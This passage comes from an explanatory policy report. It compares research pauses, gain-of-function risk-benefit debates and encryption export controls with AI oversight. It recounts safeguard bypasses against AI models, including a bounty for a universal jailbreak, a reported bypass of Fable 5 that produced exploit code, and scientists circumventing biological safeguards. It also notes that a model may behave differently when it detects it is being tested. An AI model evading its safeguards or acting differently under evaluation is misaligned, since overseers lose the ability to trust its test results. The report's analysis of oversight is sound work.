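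A pause also needs a defined scope, so that people know what to stop and useful work can continue. The 2014 pause at first covered Baric's mouse research, which later had to be exempted. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its new secure systems before other research, which helped keep the pause from delaying the work needed to end it. AI companies can enforce a scope more directly than a funding agency can, by cutting off a model's tools or internet access. NIH mostly had to rely on scientists to recognise that the pause covered their experiments.

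The condition for ending a pause should be one that outsiders can check. They could see whether the government had adopted a framework in 2017, but they can't observe OpenAI's confidence in its safeguards. OpenAI's condition would have been stronger if training could restart only after METR or another independent group had tested the repairs, although that might have made the halt longer. Amodei now wants legislation that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. If a regulator or licensed tester made that judgement, a company could no longer end a pause by declaring itself satisfied.

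The 2012 and 2014 pauses relied on leverage that no funder or group of signatories has over AI. In 2014, one government paid for much of the relevant research and could stop it by withholding money. Even the voluntary moratorium of 2012 covered most of a small field, so a laboratory that stopped had little reason to fear that its rivals were getting ahead. If Anthropic stops training, OpenAI and Chinese companies can continue.

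Amodei, quoted by ABC News, estimates that the leading US companies are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than a year. A company that delays by six weeks could therefore lose much of its lead. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16 percent on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors were not alarmed, though other news could have moved the price. A year-long delay would be much more likely to alarm them.

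In a July 2026 open letter quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, employees of AI companies asked for government support for an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. Asking for these tools is more modest than asking for an immediate halt, and it is sensible because a government that agreed to a pause today would have few ways to check whether others were keeping to it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that it was important to start building such tools.

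Whether companies' own delays are enough depends on how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He wants to slow down instead, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies that reducing the risks that far would take many years, much longer than the US lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. If China refused, he would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing the race.

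Nobody knows how long the safety work will take, so it would be unwise to rely on Amodei's more optimistic view. But Lifland's plan needs a pause that works between rival governments, and none of the biological pauses offers a model for that. The scientists in 2012 trusted one another enough to accept a promise. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement led by the US and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, with verification at its centre because the two countries don't trust each other. Verification would also be harder to start than the 2014 pause, when NIH had a list of the projects it funded, because inspectors would first have to find out who was training which models.

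## Weighing risks against benefits

To end the 2014 funding pause, US officials had to decide when the knowledge from an experiment is worth the risk of a pandemic. The NSABB's original charge, in 2004, already included guidelines for analysing the risks and benefits of dual-use research, according to the National Academies. But during the pause, two scientific estimates of the risk from the same kind of experiment differed by a factor of about 40 million.

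### What the government commissioned

NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to assess the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It also commissioned an ethical analysis from Michael Selgelid, a philosopher at Monash University. The NSABB would draw on both in its advice.

Gryphon's roughly 1,000-page *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research* (2016) was most useful on accidents. The risk of an accident depends on how often laboratory workers become infected, how likely an infection is to spread outside and how many people would then die. Gryphon had too little data on human error and laboratory infections to estimate the absolute risk reliably, so it compared the risk from altered viruses with the risk from natural ones in the same kind of laboratory. If workers make mistakes equally often with both, the unknown accident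 rate cancels out, and only the effects of the alteration remain.

This method can rank experiments, but it can't show whether any of them is safe enough to fund. Whether a tenfold increase in risk is acceptable depends on how serious the original risk was.

Deliberate misuse was harder to quantify because nobody knows how many people would try to steal a virus or recreate it from a published paper. Gryphon also had no common unit for benefits as different as a better vaccine and a better understanding of how flu spreads, so it mostly described them in words.

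Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, offered principles for judging a study, such as that its benefits should be in proportion to its risks. He treated acceptability as a matter of degree, which suits a subject with little data but leaves reviewers to decide how acceptable a study must be to go ahead.

In May 2016 the NSABB concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight, and that some studies should not go ahead because their potential benefits didn't justify the risks. It recommended that experts review proposals in this subset against a set of principles before funding. The board could not have used a numerical limit on risk, because nobody had a reliable risk estimate to compare with it.

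### Two calculations for one experiment

*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), by the Harvard epidemiologist Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who directed a health security centre in Baltimore, is the best-known attempt to put an absolute figure on the risk. They looked at work that makes bird flu spread between mammals and, like insurers, multiplied the probability of a disaster by its consequences.

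One estimate of the pandemic risk from dual-use pathogen research starts with US reports on laboratories that handle select agents. From 2004 to 2010, workers in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, caught four infections. The reports covered 2,044 laboratory-years (a laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for one year), so the chance of an infection was about 0.2% per laboratory-year. In published models, an infected worker had a 5% to 60% chance of setting off uncontrolled spread. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does such research.

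Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population. H5N1 had killed nearly 60% of people with confirmed infections, but a much weaker version might kill only 1%. With a world population of about 7 billion at the time of the estimate, a pandemic could therefore kill between 20 million and 1.6 billion people, according to the corrected figures in Lipsitch and Inglesby's erratum (2015). The expected toll is between 2,000 and 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year. This is an average over a very long time, and in almost every year nobody would die.

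Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, objected that these figures ignored the precautions in laboratories like his own in Rotterdam. None of the reported infections involved a virus. About 10,000 people a year had access to the laboratories over the seven years, so he put the risk at less than 1 in 70,000 per worker per year. He then reduced it in three steps:

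- He divided it by 10 for sealed cabinets, protective equipment and experienced staff who handle animals in pairs.
- He took off 65% because the staff were vaccinated against H5N1.
- He took off 80% of the remainder because anyone exposed would immediately receive antiviral drugs.

The result was about 1 in 10 million per worker per year, or 1 in a million for a laboratory with ten workers.

To estimate the chance of spread, Fouchier started with the same 5% to 60%. He divided it by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would give off less virus, and by another 100 because a quarantined worker would meet at most one person instead of around 100. He then halved the result because the viruses had adapted to ferrets and spread less well than pandemic flu. He concluded that an infection would spread beyond his laboratory less than once in 33 billion years, and called the risk "negligible".

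| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Infection, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.0001% |
| Spread, if someone is infected | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% |
| Infection that spreads, per laboratory-year | 0.01% to 0.1% | Less than 1 in 33 billion |
| Deaths in a pandemic | 20 million to 1.6 billion | No figure, but he thought this range unrealistic |
| Expected deaths, per laboratory-year | 2,000 to 1.6 million | Not calculated |

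At the upper end of each range, the chances of an infection that spreads differ by a factor of about 40 million. The infection rates differ by a factor of 2,000 and the chances of spread by a factor of 20,000. Most of this difference comes from the 10 and the two 100s, which multiply to 100,000. The remaining factor of 400 comes from everything else, including the vaccine, the drugs and the lack of viral infections in the reports.

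These three numbers were also the weakest part of the calculation. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, called the factor of 10 arbitrary. They estimated from clinical data that drugs and a vaccine would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, if both worked and the worker got the drugs quickly. They also accused Fouchier of counting some protections twice, because many workers in the original reports had already received vaccines and prompt treatment.

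The second factor of 100 is right only if somebody notices the infection in time. If one infection in 20 went unnoticed, quarantine could reduce the average chance of spread by a factor of 20 at most, however well it worked in the other 19 cases. The antiviral drugs also depend on somebody noticing the infection. Multiplying the factors treats the precautions as independent, but a single unnoticed accident could defeat several at once.

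Lipsitch and Inglesby also corrected how Fouchier estimated the infection rate from a record of zero infections. When no one has observed an event in a given number of years, the usual 95% upper limit on its annual rate is three divided by that number, but Fouchier had divided one by it. Using three gives a limit of about 0.15% for 2,044 laboratory-years, hardly lower than the 0.2% he was disputing. The true limit would be higher still, because only some of those years involved work with viruses.

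Their own estimate has weaknesses too, and they listed several. Better-equipped laboratories may be safer than average, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. But their 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels, which probably made the infection rate look too low. They also counted only deaths from accidents, not from theft or the misuse of published results.

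A range from 2,000 to 1.6 million is too wide to guide a close decision, but even the low end is a serious risk for one laboratory to impose on the public. The low end is also easier to defend than an estimate of once in 33 billion years.

### Why more accident data didn't help

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' *Supplementary material for “Human error in high-biocontainment labs”* (2019) gives a total of 749 incidents that select-agent laboratories reported between 2009 and 2015. But most incidents aren't infections, and such totals mostly concern ordinary laboratories, which Fouchier thought were a poor guide to his own.

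The two sides drew opposite conclusions from the accidents at federal laboratories in 2014. Lipsitch and Inglesby concluded that human error could defeat any list of precautions. When staff sent out dangerous material by mistake, the best biosafety cabinets in their own laboratory couldn't protect workers at the laboratory that received it.

In *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, Fouchier (2015) couldn't see how these incidents affected his figures, since they had caused no infections. But he conceded that the factor of 10 was an assumption that needed more analysis, that some bird flu strains had no readily available vaccine, and that safety equipment can't stop someone from deliberately removing a virus.

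Data from his own laboratory couldn't have settled the matter either. By the same rule of three, a laboratory would need about three million years without an infection to confirm a rate below one in a million. Lipsitch and Inglesby asked the CDC to break down incidents by laboratory safety level, which would have improved the averages but still wouldn't have shown how much safer than average a particular laboratory was.

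They also pointed out that when an estimated risk is very low, the chance that the calculation is wrong may be greater than the estimate itself. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that Fouchier's reasoning is wrong and the true risk is the low end of their range, 0.01% a year. That possibility alone gives a risk of 1 in 10 million a year, more than 3,000 times his estimate. If a pandemic killed 20 million people, the expected toll would be two deaths a year.

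The number of deaths is as uncertain as the probabilities. In a similar calculation, Klotz (2019) estimated 8,700 expected deaths per laboratory-year using one fatality rate and 109 using another. Accident reports can't narrow that range, because the fatality rate depends on how an engineered virus would behave in people, which nobody can ethically test.

### What the experiments were worth

Supporters of the experiments thought the work had settled the important question of whether dangerous bird flu could become transmissible between mammals. Casadevall, Howard and Imperiale (2014), in *Reply to “Can limited scientific value of potential pandemic pathogen experiments justify the risks?”*, wrote that it gave "unequivocal evidence" that the virus could, which would help governments prepare.

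Lipsitch and Inglesby didn't dispute the finding but saw no sign that it had changed how governments prepared for H5N1. Some countries had been stockpiling vaccines before the experiments, and still were. They also argued that officials should compare the experiments with other uses of the same money, such as safer flu research or better surveillance. These alternatives could also lead to unforeseen discoveries, which are a common argument for risky research.

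The comparison also has an ethical basis. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) cited the Nuremberg Code, the 1947 rules for experiments on people. Under the code, research that risks human life must offer benefits that outweigh the risk and that safer methods can't provide. People at risk from an escaped virus never agreed to take part in an experiment, so it would be odd to protect them less than volunteers.

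Casadevall and his colleagues replied that total funding was not fixed, because public worry about flu might bring in money for several kinds of research. That weakens the argument about cost, but a safer way of getting the same knowledge would be preferable even if money were unlimited.

Fouchier argued in defence of the experiments that viruses adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in people, which lowers the risk but also reduces the experiments' benefits. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that if a quarter of such strains were dangerous to people and the rest harmless, the risk would fall to a quarter of their estimate, which is still high. But health officials who used the results to identify threatening viruses in nature would be looking for the wrong strain at least three times out of four. Uncertainty about whether ferret results apply to people therefore weakens the case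 for the experiments more than it lowers the danger.

### Eight criteria and three projects

The 2017 framework replaced calculation with expert judgement. When a funding agency thought a proposal would involve an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, it referred the proposal to a committee at the US health department. The department could support the research only if it met eight criteria:

1. Independent experts had found it scientifically sound.
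2. The pathogen was a credible source of a future human pandemic.
3. The potential benefits to society justified the potential risks.
4. No equally effective and less risky method could answer the same question.
5. The researchers and their institution could do the work safely and respond quickly to accidents.
6. They were expected to communicate the results responsibly.
7. The funding arrangements allowed continuing oversight.
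8. The research was ethically justifiable.

Under the third criterion, reviewers make the comparison that Gryphon couldn't make in numbers. The fourth is more practical, since a virologist who doesn't know the absolute risk of either experiment can often still say whether a weakened strain would answer the research question. The fourth criterion also makes the principle from the Nuremberg Code part of a funding rule.

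By early 2023 the department had reviewed only three projects. It approved bird flu work by Kawaoka and Fouchier, but the public learned of this from a news report in *Science* in February 2019. The department did not name the reviewers or publish their reasons. Some confidentiality protects unpublished ideas and the reviewers. But people whom an accident might harm couldn't find out how the reviewers had weighed that risk, or whether any of them had a stake in the research.

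In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) called for the government to publish each review before the work began and to require approval from senior officials. Publishing the reviews would also have helped with consistency, because later applicants could have seen how the committee applied its criteria.

Three reviews in five years could mean that few scientists proposed such work, or that agencies failed to refer it. In *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found reason to suspect the second explanation. The framework covered research "reasonably anticipated" to involve enhanced pathogens, but the health department had not defined that standard. Agency staff had to interpret the phrase themselves, and the committee never saw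 proposals they judged to fall outside it. The auditors recommended that the department define the standard and share more information about its reviews.

### A ban that still needs weighing

The 2026 policy makes part of this judgement in advance. The U.S. Government has decided that the benefits of "dangerous gain-of-function research" don't justify the risks, so reviewers don't have to weigh each project individually. A ban makes sense when estimates of the risk vary so widely and a mistake could kill millions. It also prevents a persuasive applicant from winning an exception. But if a banned experiment is the only way to answer an urgent question, the policy has no procedure for approving it.

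Borderline projects still need a full risk-benefit assessment. The policy leaves the independent review body to write its own criteria, and it's unclear how much the benefits will count, since the review is mainly meant to keep out banned research. The eight criteria of 2017 would be a reasonable starting point, especially the one about safer alternatives.

In urgent cases, an agency head can request the faster review only if the potential benefits exceed the potential risks. The agency head must therefore answer the review's central question before the reviewers have considered it.

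### Measuring uplift

AI developers and governments have adopted uplift, a relative measure much like Gryphon's comparison of altered viruses with natural ones. A trial can measure uplift by giving a randomly chosen half of a group an AI system and setting everyone the same tasks.

The best evidence from a physical laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled the process of producing a virus from genetic material. All could use the internet, and about half could also use language models.

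In the trial, 5.2% of participants with language models completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. These percentages represent about four and five people, respectively, so the result is less reassuring than it looks. Even if AI help had doubled the number who succeeded, the difference would probably not have been statistically significant.

The people with AI help did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. A later Bayesian analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore the most likely result, but the models may have slightly reduced people's success or more than doubled it.

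Developers have since replaced these mid-2025 models, but nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. A trial takes months to run and analyse, so its results may describe systems that few people still use.

Computer tests are faster but can give very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity-related problems as novices with only the internet. Much of the difference between the two studies may come from practical skills, such as keeping cells alive, that written advice doesn't easily teach. A developer could overestimate the present danger by relying only on computer tests, or underestimate it by relying on the 2025 laboratory trial.

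Expected harm depends on uplift, but also on how many people would attempt an attack, what share would succeed without AI and how much damage they would do. A 1.4-fold uplift adds only 0.4 successes per 10,000 attempts if one in 10,000 would succeed anyway, but an alarming 400 if one in ten would. Nobody has good figures for these other quantities, which is also why Gryphon's attempt to quantify misuse failed.

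Researchers have measured the benefits even less. Safety tests usually measure how much a model helps a would-be attacker, and rarely how much it speeds up a vaccine team's work. A trial of benefits would need trained biologists working on real projects, perhaps for years, and it would be hard to tell which later treatments resulted from the model's help. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that some people have downplayed what AI can currently do for biology, and that AI-generated designs may not work when made. Such limits would reduce the benefits as well as the danger.

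The 2025 trial could also count as evidence of benefits. A novice who learns to grow cells with a chatbot's help might be a student as easily as an attacker, and the estimate of 1.4 would apply to both. The benefits of an unrestricted model, like those of the flu experiments, are best judged against the alternatives. If a restricted model helps biologists almost as much, the unrestricted one adds little benefit to offset its extra risk.

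### Can developers measure AI risk better?

AI developers can test some risks more directly than virologists can. A developer can give a model 30,000 dangerous requests before release, but a virologist can't release a virus 30,000 times to see how often it spreads. If the model refused every request, the rule of three would put its failure rate on requests of that kind below 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. The developer could repeat the test after every change to the model. An AI company can also switch off a safeguard and measure the difference, whereas Fouchier had no way to test his factor of 10.

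Confidence in the test results applies only to requests like those tested, and attackers will look for other kinds. Even a small failure rate can matter at a large scale, since a rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce 100 failures in a million dangerous requests. A model might also behave differently if it can detect that it's being tested.

Companies can pay outsiders to find unfamiliar attacks. According to the Congressional Research Service, OpenAI is offering up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets around ChatGPT's biological safeguards. Companies can also learn from actual use. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that working scientists had circumvented its biological safeguards, including some that block access from certain regions. Anthropic did not claim that they meant any harm. The report is useful evidence that the safeguards can fail, but it gives little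 indication of how often an attacker would succeed.

Repeated testing is therefore much better at measuring what a model will do than what people will do with it. To measure the latter, governments could pay for ongoing uplift trials, with new volunteers for each generation of models and enough of them to detect a doubling in the success rate. The same laboratories could test experienced biologists alongside the novices, with and without the safeguards. Developers would then have some idea of how much useful work each restriction prevents, which the NSABB never had for flu research.

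## Export licences for encryption and for AI models

Export law, unlike conditions on research funding, binds companies that take no public money. The US used it to restrict strong encryption for decades, and in June 2026 used it for 18 days against two AI models. In both cases companies struggled to tell foreign users from American ones, and Americans lost access too.

### How encryption licensing worked

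Until late 1996, most encryption products were on the US Munitions List, along with tanks and missiles. A company that wanted to sell one abroad applied to the State Department, which consulted the NSA. Officials decided case by case, considering the strength of the encryption, the customer and the destination. Banks could often get licences for strong products that protected money transfers. But a company selling ordinary software to millions of people couldn't apply for a separate licence for each buyer.

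In 1992 the US government and the software industry agreed that mass-market software using either of two approved ciphers, RC2 and RC4, could get quick export approval if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Companies then had to sell a weak product everywhere or maintain two versions. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, offered 128-bit encryption in the US and 40-bit encryption abroad. Many Americans used the 40-bit version because the stronger one was inconvenient to get.

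The software company Lotus found a compromise in 1996. The international version of its Notes program used 64-bit keys but sent 24 bits of each key along with the message, in a form only the NSA could read. The NSA therefore had to guess 40 bits, while anyone else had to guess all 64.

The arms rules also treated disclosing technical data to a foreigner inside the US as an export, now called a deemed export. In principle, a professor could break export law by sharing such data with foreign students in class. Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law in Cleveland, feared that he would need a licence to admit foreign students.

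Officials made an exception for print. In 1994 they let an engineer, Phil Karn, export a cryptography textbook containing source code, the instructions that programmers write. They refused to let him export a disk with the same code, because a computer could use the disk immediately. This distinction did little to delay the spread of encryption software abroad. In 1997, volunteers in Europe scanned a printed copy of the source code for PGP, a popular encryption program, and rebuilt the software from it.

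In November 1996, President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which handles exports with both civilian and military uses. Exporters still needed licences, but for two years they could sell 56-bit products abroad if they promised to develop "key recovery", which would give officials with legal authority a way to obtain users' keys. Anticipating two objections, Clinton's executive order declared that encryption exports could harm national security even if comparable foreign products existed, and that software should be controlled because of its function, regardless of any information the code might also convey.

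### What a 40-bit key protected

A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. An attacker with no better method can try keys one at a time until the decrypted message makes sense, which on average means trying about half of them.

In January 1997 RSA Data Security offered $1,000 to anyone who could break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key. Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, did it in three and a half hours with about 250 idle university workstations. Together they tested about 100 billion keys an hour and found the right one after trying roughly a third of the possible keys. The attack cost almost nothing because the university already owned the machines.

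The federal encryption standard of 1977, DES, used 56-bit keys. There are 65,536 times as many possible 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys, and trying them all at Goldberg's rate would have taken about 82 years. But in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a DES message in 56 hours with a machine it had built for less than $250,000. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second.

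| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try all at the Berkeley rate, 1997 | Time to try all at the rate of the 1998 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 11 hours | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 82 years | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 4 × 10²³ years | 10²⁰ years |

(The comparison is rough, because the two contests used different ciphers.)

Two months after the DES break, the White House announced that companies could export 56-bit products without promising key recovery. A non-profit group could already read what those products protected, and foreign intelligence agencies had far larger budgets. Any fixed numerical limit goes out of date as computers improve. A limit on key length protects users less over time, and a computing threshold for AI models covers more and more ordinary models.

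### Why the controls largely ended in 2000

The White House announced a much broader relaxation of encryption export controls in September 1999, and the Commerce Department published the new rules on 14 January 2000. Companies could now sell retail encryption products with keys of any length to most foreign customers after a single technical review. Programmers could post open-source encryption code online if they notified officials. Restrictions remained on exports to embargoed countries and on some sales to foreign governments.

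The foreign availability argument, that a control is pointless when people can get an equivalent product abroad, had become hard to dismiss. In June 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the US, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. The count didn't show how many people used these products or how well they worked. But a foreign government or criminal group needed only one good product, so the controls could no longer keep strong encryption from determined buyers.

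The same count alarmed US companies, which saw foreign competitors selling products that they could not. The National Academies' 1996 study had estimated that US companies were losing at least a few hundred million dollars in sales a year. By 1999, more than half the members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to loosen the controls. France and Germany also endorsed wider use of strong encryption that year, so the US had little hope of persuading its allies to keep similar limits.

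The government's preferred alternative, the Clipper chip, had already failed. The chip, proposed in 1993, would encrypt telephone calls strongly while two federal agencies each held half of the key. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could block the government's access and keep the encryption. Few people outside government bought the chip, and foreign customers had no reason to want US officials to hold their keys. Later plans for key recovery met the same objection.

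The government had also found the law hard to enforce against individuals. Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP in 1991 and gave it away, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet and could not be recalled. Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether he had illegally exported it, which frightened other programmers, but they dropped the case in January 1996 without charges.

Of the reasons encryption controls were relaxed, the court cases are the easiest to overstate. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued in 1995 because he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. In May 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 that source code can be protected speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. But the court withdrew that decision in September, when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel, so the ruling is not a legal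 precedent. The government changed its rules before any rehearing took place. A district court dismissed the case in 2003 after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein.

The ruling in Junger's case still stands. In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court did not strike down the export rules, but sent the case back so that a lower court could consider the January 2000 changes to them. The ruling came after those changes, so it could not have caused them.

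The government probably relaxed its export controls mainly because encryption was available abroad and because of commercial pressure. The failure of Clipper had also left officials without a compromise to offer. The Bernstein case probably mattered most for open-source code. The new rules let people do almost everything Bernstein had sued to do, which spared the government the risk of losing in the Supreme Court.

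### What the controls achieved and left behind

The National Academies' study gave the controls' purposes as delaying the spread of strong encryption and giving officials a way to monitor and influence commercial products. Defenders of the controls therefore didn't need to show that they kept strong encryption from every adversary. Because most people keep the settings their software comes with, the NSA could read a lot of ordinary traffic if popular US programs had weak encryption abroad, even while better programs were available. Inman recalled that strong encryption spread more slowly than he had feared, which is consistent with the controls having delayed it, although there may have been other reasons.

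The delay was probably real, but the public can't judge whether it justified the harm because the intelligence the NSA gained is still largely secret. Some of the harm became known only in 2015.

Web servers had included weakened "export-grade" modes so that they could connect to export versions of browsers, and many still had them 15 years after the rules changed. In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack that let someone who could intercept a connection make the browser and server use a 512-bit RSA key. (RSA keys need to be much longer than the keys discussed above because attackers can factor them instead of guessing.) Breaking such a key took hours and about $100 worth of rented computing. At the time of the announcement, about 37 percent of web servers with certificates that browsers trusted were vulnerable, including the NSA's public website.

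Two months later, researchers described a similar attack, Logjam, on Diffie and Hellman's key exchange method. It affected 8.4 percent of the million most popular websites. About 82 percent of the vulnerable servers shared the same 512-bit number, so an attacker could spend a week on calculations for that number once and then break individual connections to those servers in about a minute each.

Companies quickly patched the flaws, and no large-scale criminal use seems to have come to light. Still, a policy meant to weaken foreigners' security had left American websites exposed long after officials abandoned it. Exporters had built the weak modes into software that other people installed and forgot about, and nobody could switch them all off.

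### Controls on intrusion software

Governments tried again to control software in 2013, this time with a more plausible target. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls. After reports that European companies were selling spyware to repressive governments, its members added controls on "intrusion software", which evades a device's defences to take data or change how programs run. The controls covered the systems for making, delivering and commanding such software, and the technology for developing it.

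Security researchers objected when the Commerce Department proposed US rules in May 2015. Researchers often have to show how to exploit a flaw to prove that it is real, so reporting one to a foreign software company might have required a licence. A multinational company might have needed one to discuss an attack with its own foreign engineers. The department received more than 260 comments, many of them hostile. That autumn Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo, reportedly because of the legal complications.

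US officials went back to the other members, and in December 2017 the members agreed to exempt vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. The US rules took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement, with a licence exception for much ordinary security work. The members had agreed that the spyware was harmful, but their wording also covered the people defending against it. A rule about AI and software flaws would face the same difficulty.

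### The 2025 rule on model weights

The first US export rule for AI models appeared on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a larger regulation on advanced chips. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for some allies.

The rule did not cover open-weight models, since their developers had already published them. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. This exemption served as a test of foreign availability, which Clinton's 1996 encryption order had deliberately excluded. As open-weight models improved, more closed models would become exempt without any official having to act.

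Ordinary customers would hardly have noticed the restriction on exporting weights, because they use a closed model without receiving its weights. But the Trump administration objected to the wider rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* quotes the Commerce Department's complaint in May 2025 that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

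According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the control on model weights was not formally repealed until 19 November 2026. So in June 2026 the US still had a written rule for exporting the weights of advanced models, but had promised not to enforce it.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

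Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a Commerce Department letter, received on 12 June, that ordered the company to cut off Fable 5 and a second model for all foreign nationals, including those in the US and its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

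The letter was an "is informed" letter, which lets the department tell one company that it now needs a licence without first making a public rule. Just Security notes that officials had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers, but never this broadly. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter and that the licence requirement would last until the department revised or withdrew it.

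The government's fullest public argument came from David Sacks, who had by then left his post as White House AI adviser. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts his version in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get around Fable 5's safeguards, and that the method made a "cyber weapon" usable. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, the company refused because it put its consumer product ahead of safety, and officials reluctantly turned to export controls.

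In its statement that evening, Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that it had received only verbal evidence of a bypass. As the company understood it, the method was mostly to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The demonstration it had seen revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a bypass. Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if officials applied the same standard to everyone, no company could release a new frontier model.

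Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added on 30 June that the bypass came from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The company's first statement had not mentioned that, in one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic then tested other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and all eight that it tried could produce the same exploit code. One was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company known for publishing its models' weights.

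In both accounts, the safeguards failed in at least one case, but the accounts differ on how much that mattered. Anthropic's evidence is more specific, and outsiders could repeat much of its comparison if they had the Amazon report. Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic chose the tests and had an interest in the result. In its two statements, Anthropic does not mention the request that Sacks says it refused.

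The government may have had another reason for the order. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. The report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said nobody had raised the issue with it.

Some people suspected that the June order was politically motivated. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought limits on their use for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control comparable models from other companies. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by emphasising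 how dangerous Mythos was; the security researcher Peter Girnus, quoted by Kahn, wrote that "eventually a government takes you at your word".

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security. He first eased them on 26 June. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes his new letter, in which he found "appropriate safeguards" in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Listed organisations no longer needed a licence, even for their foreign employees, and Anthropic no longer needed one for its own foreign employees.

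The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports that in exchange Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. It also promised officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, though it had already worked with government testers for nearly two years.

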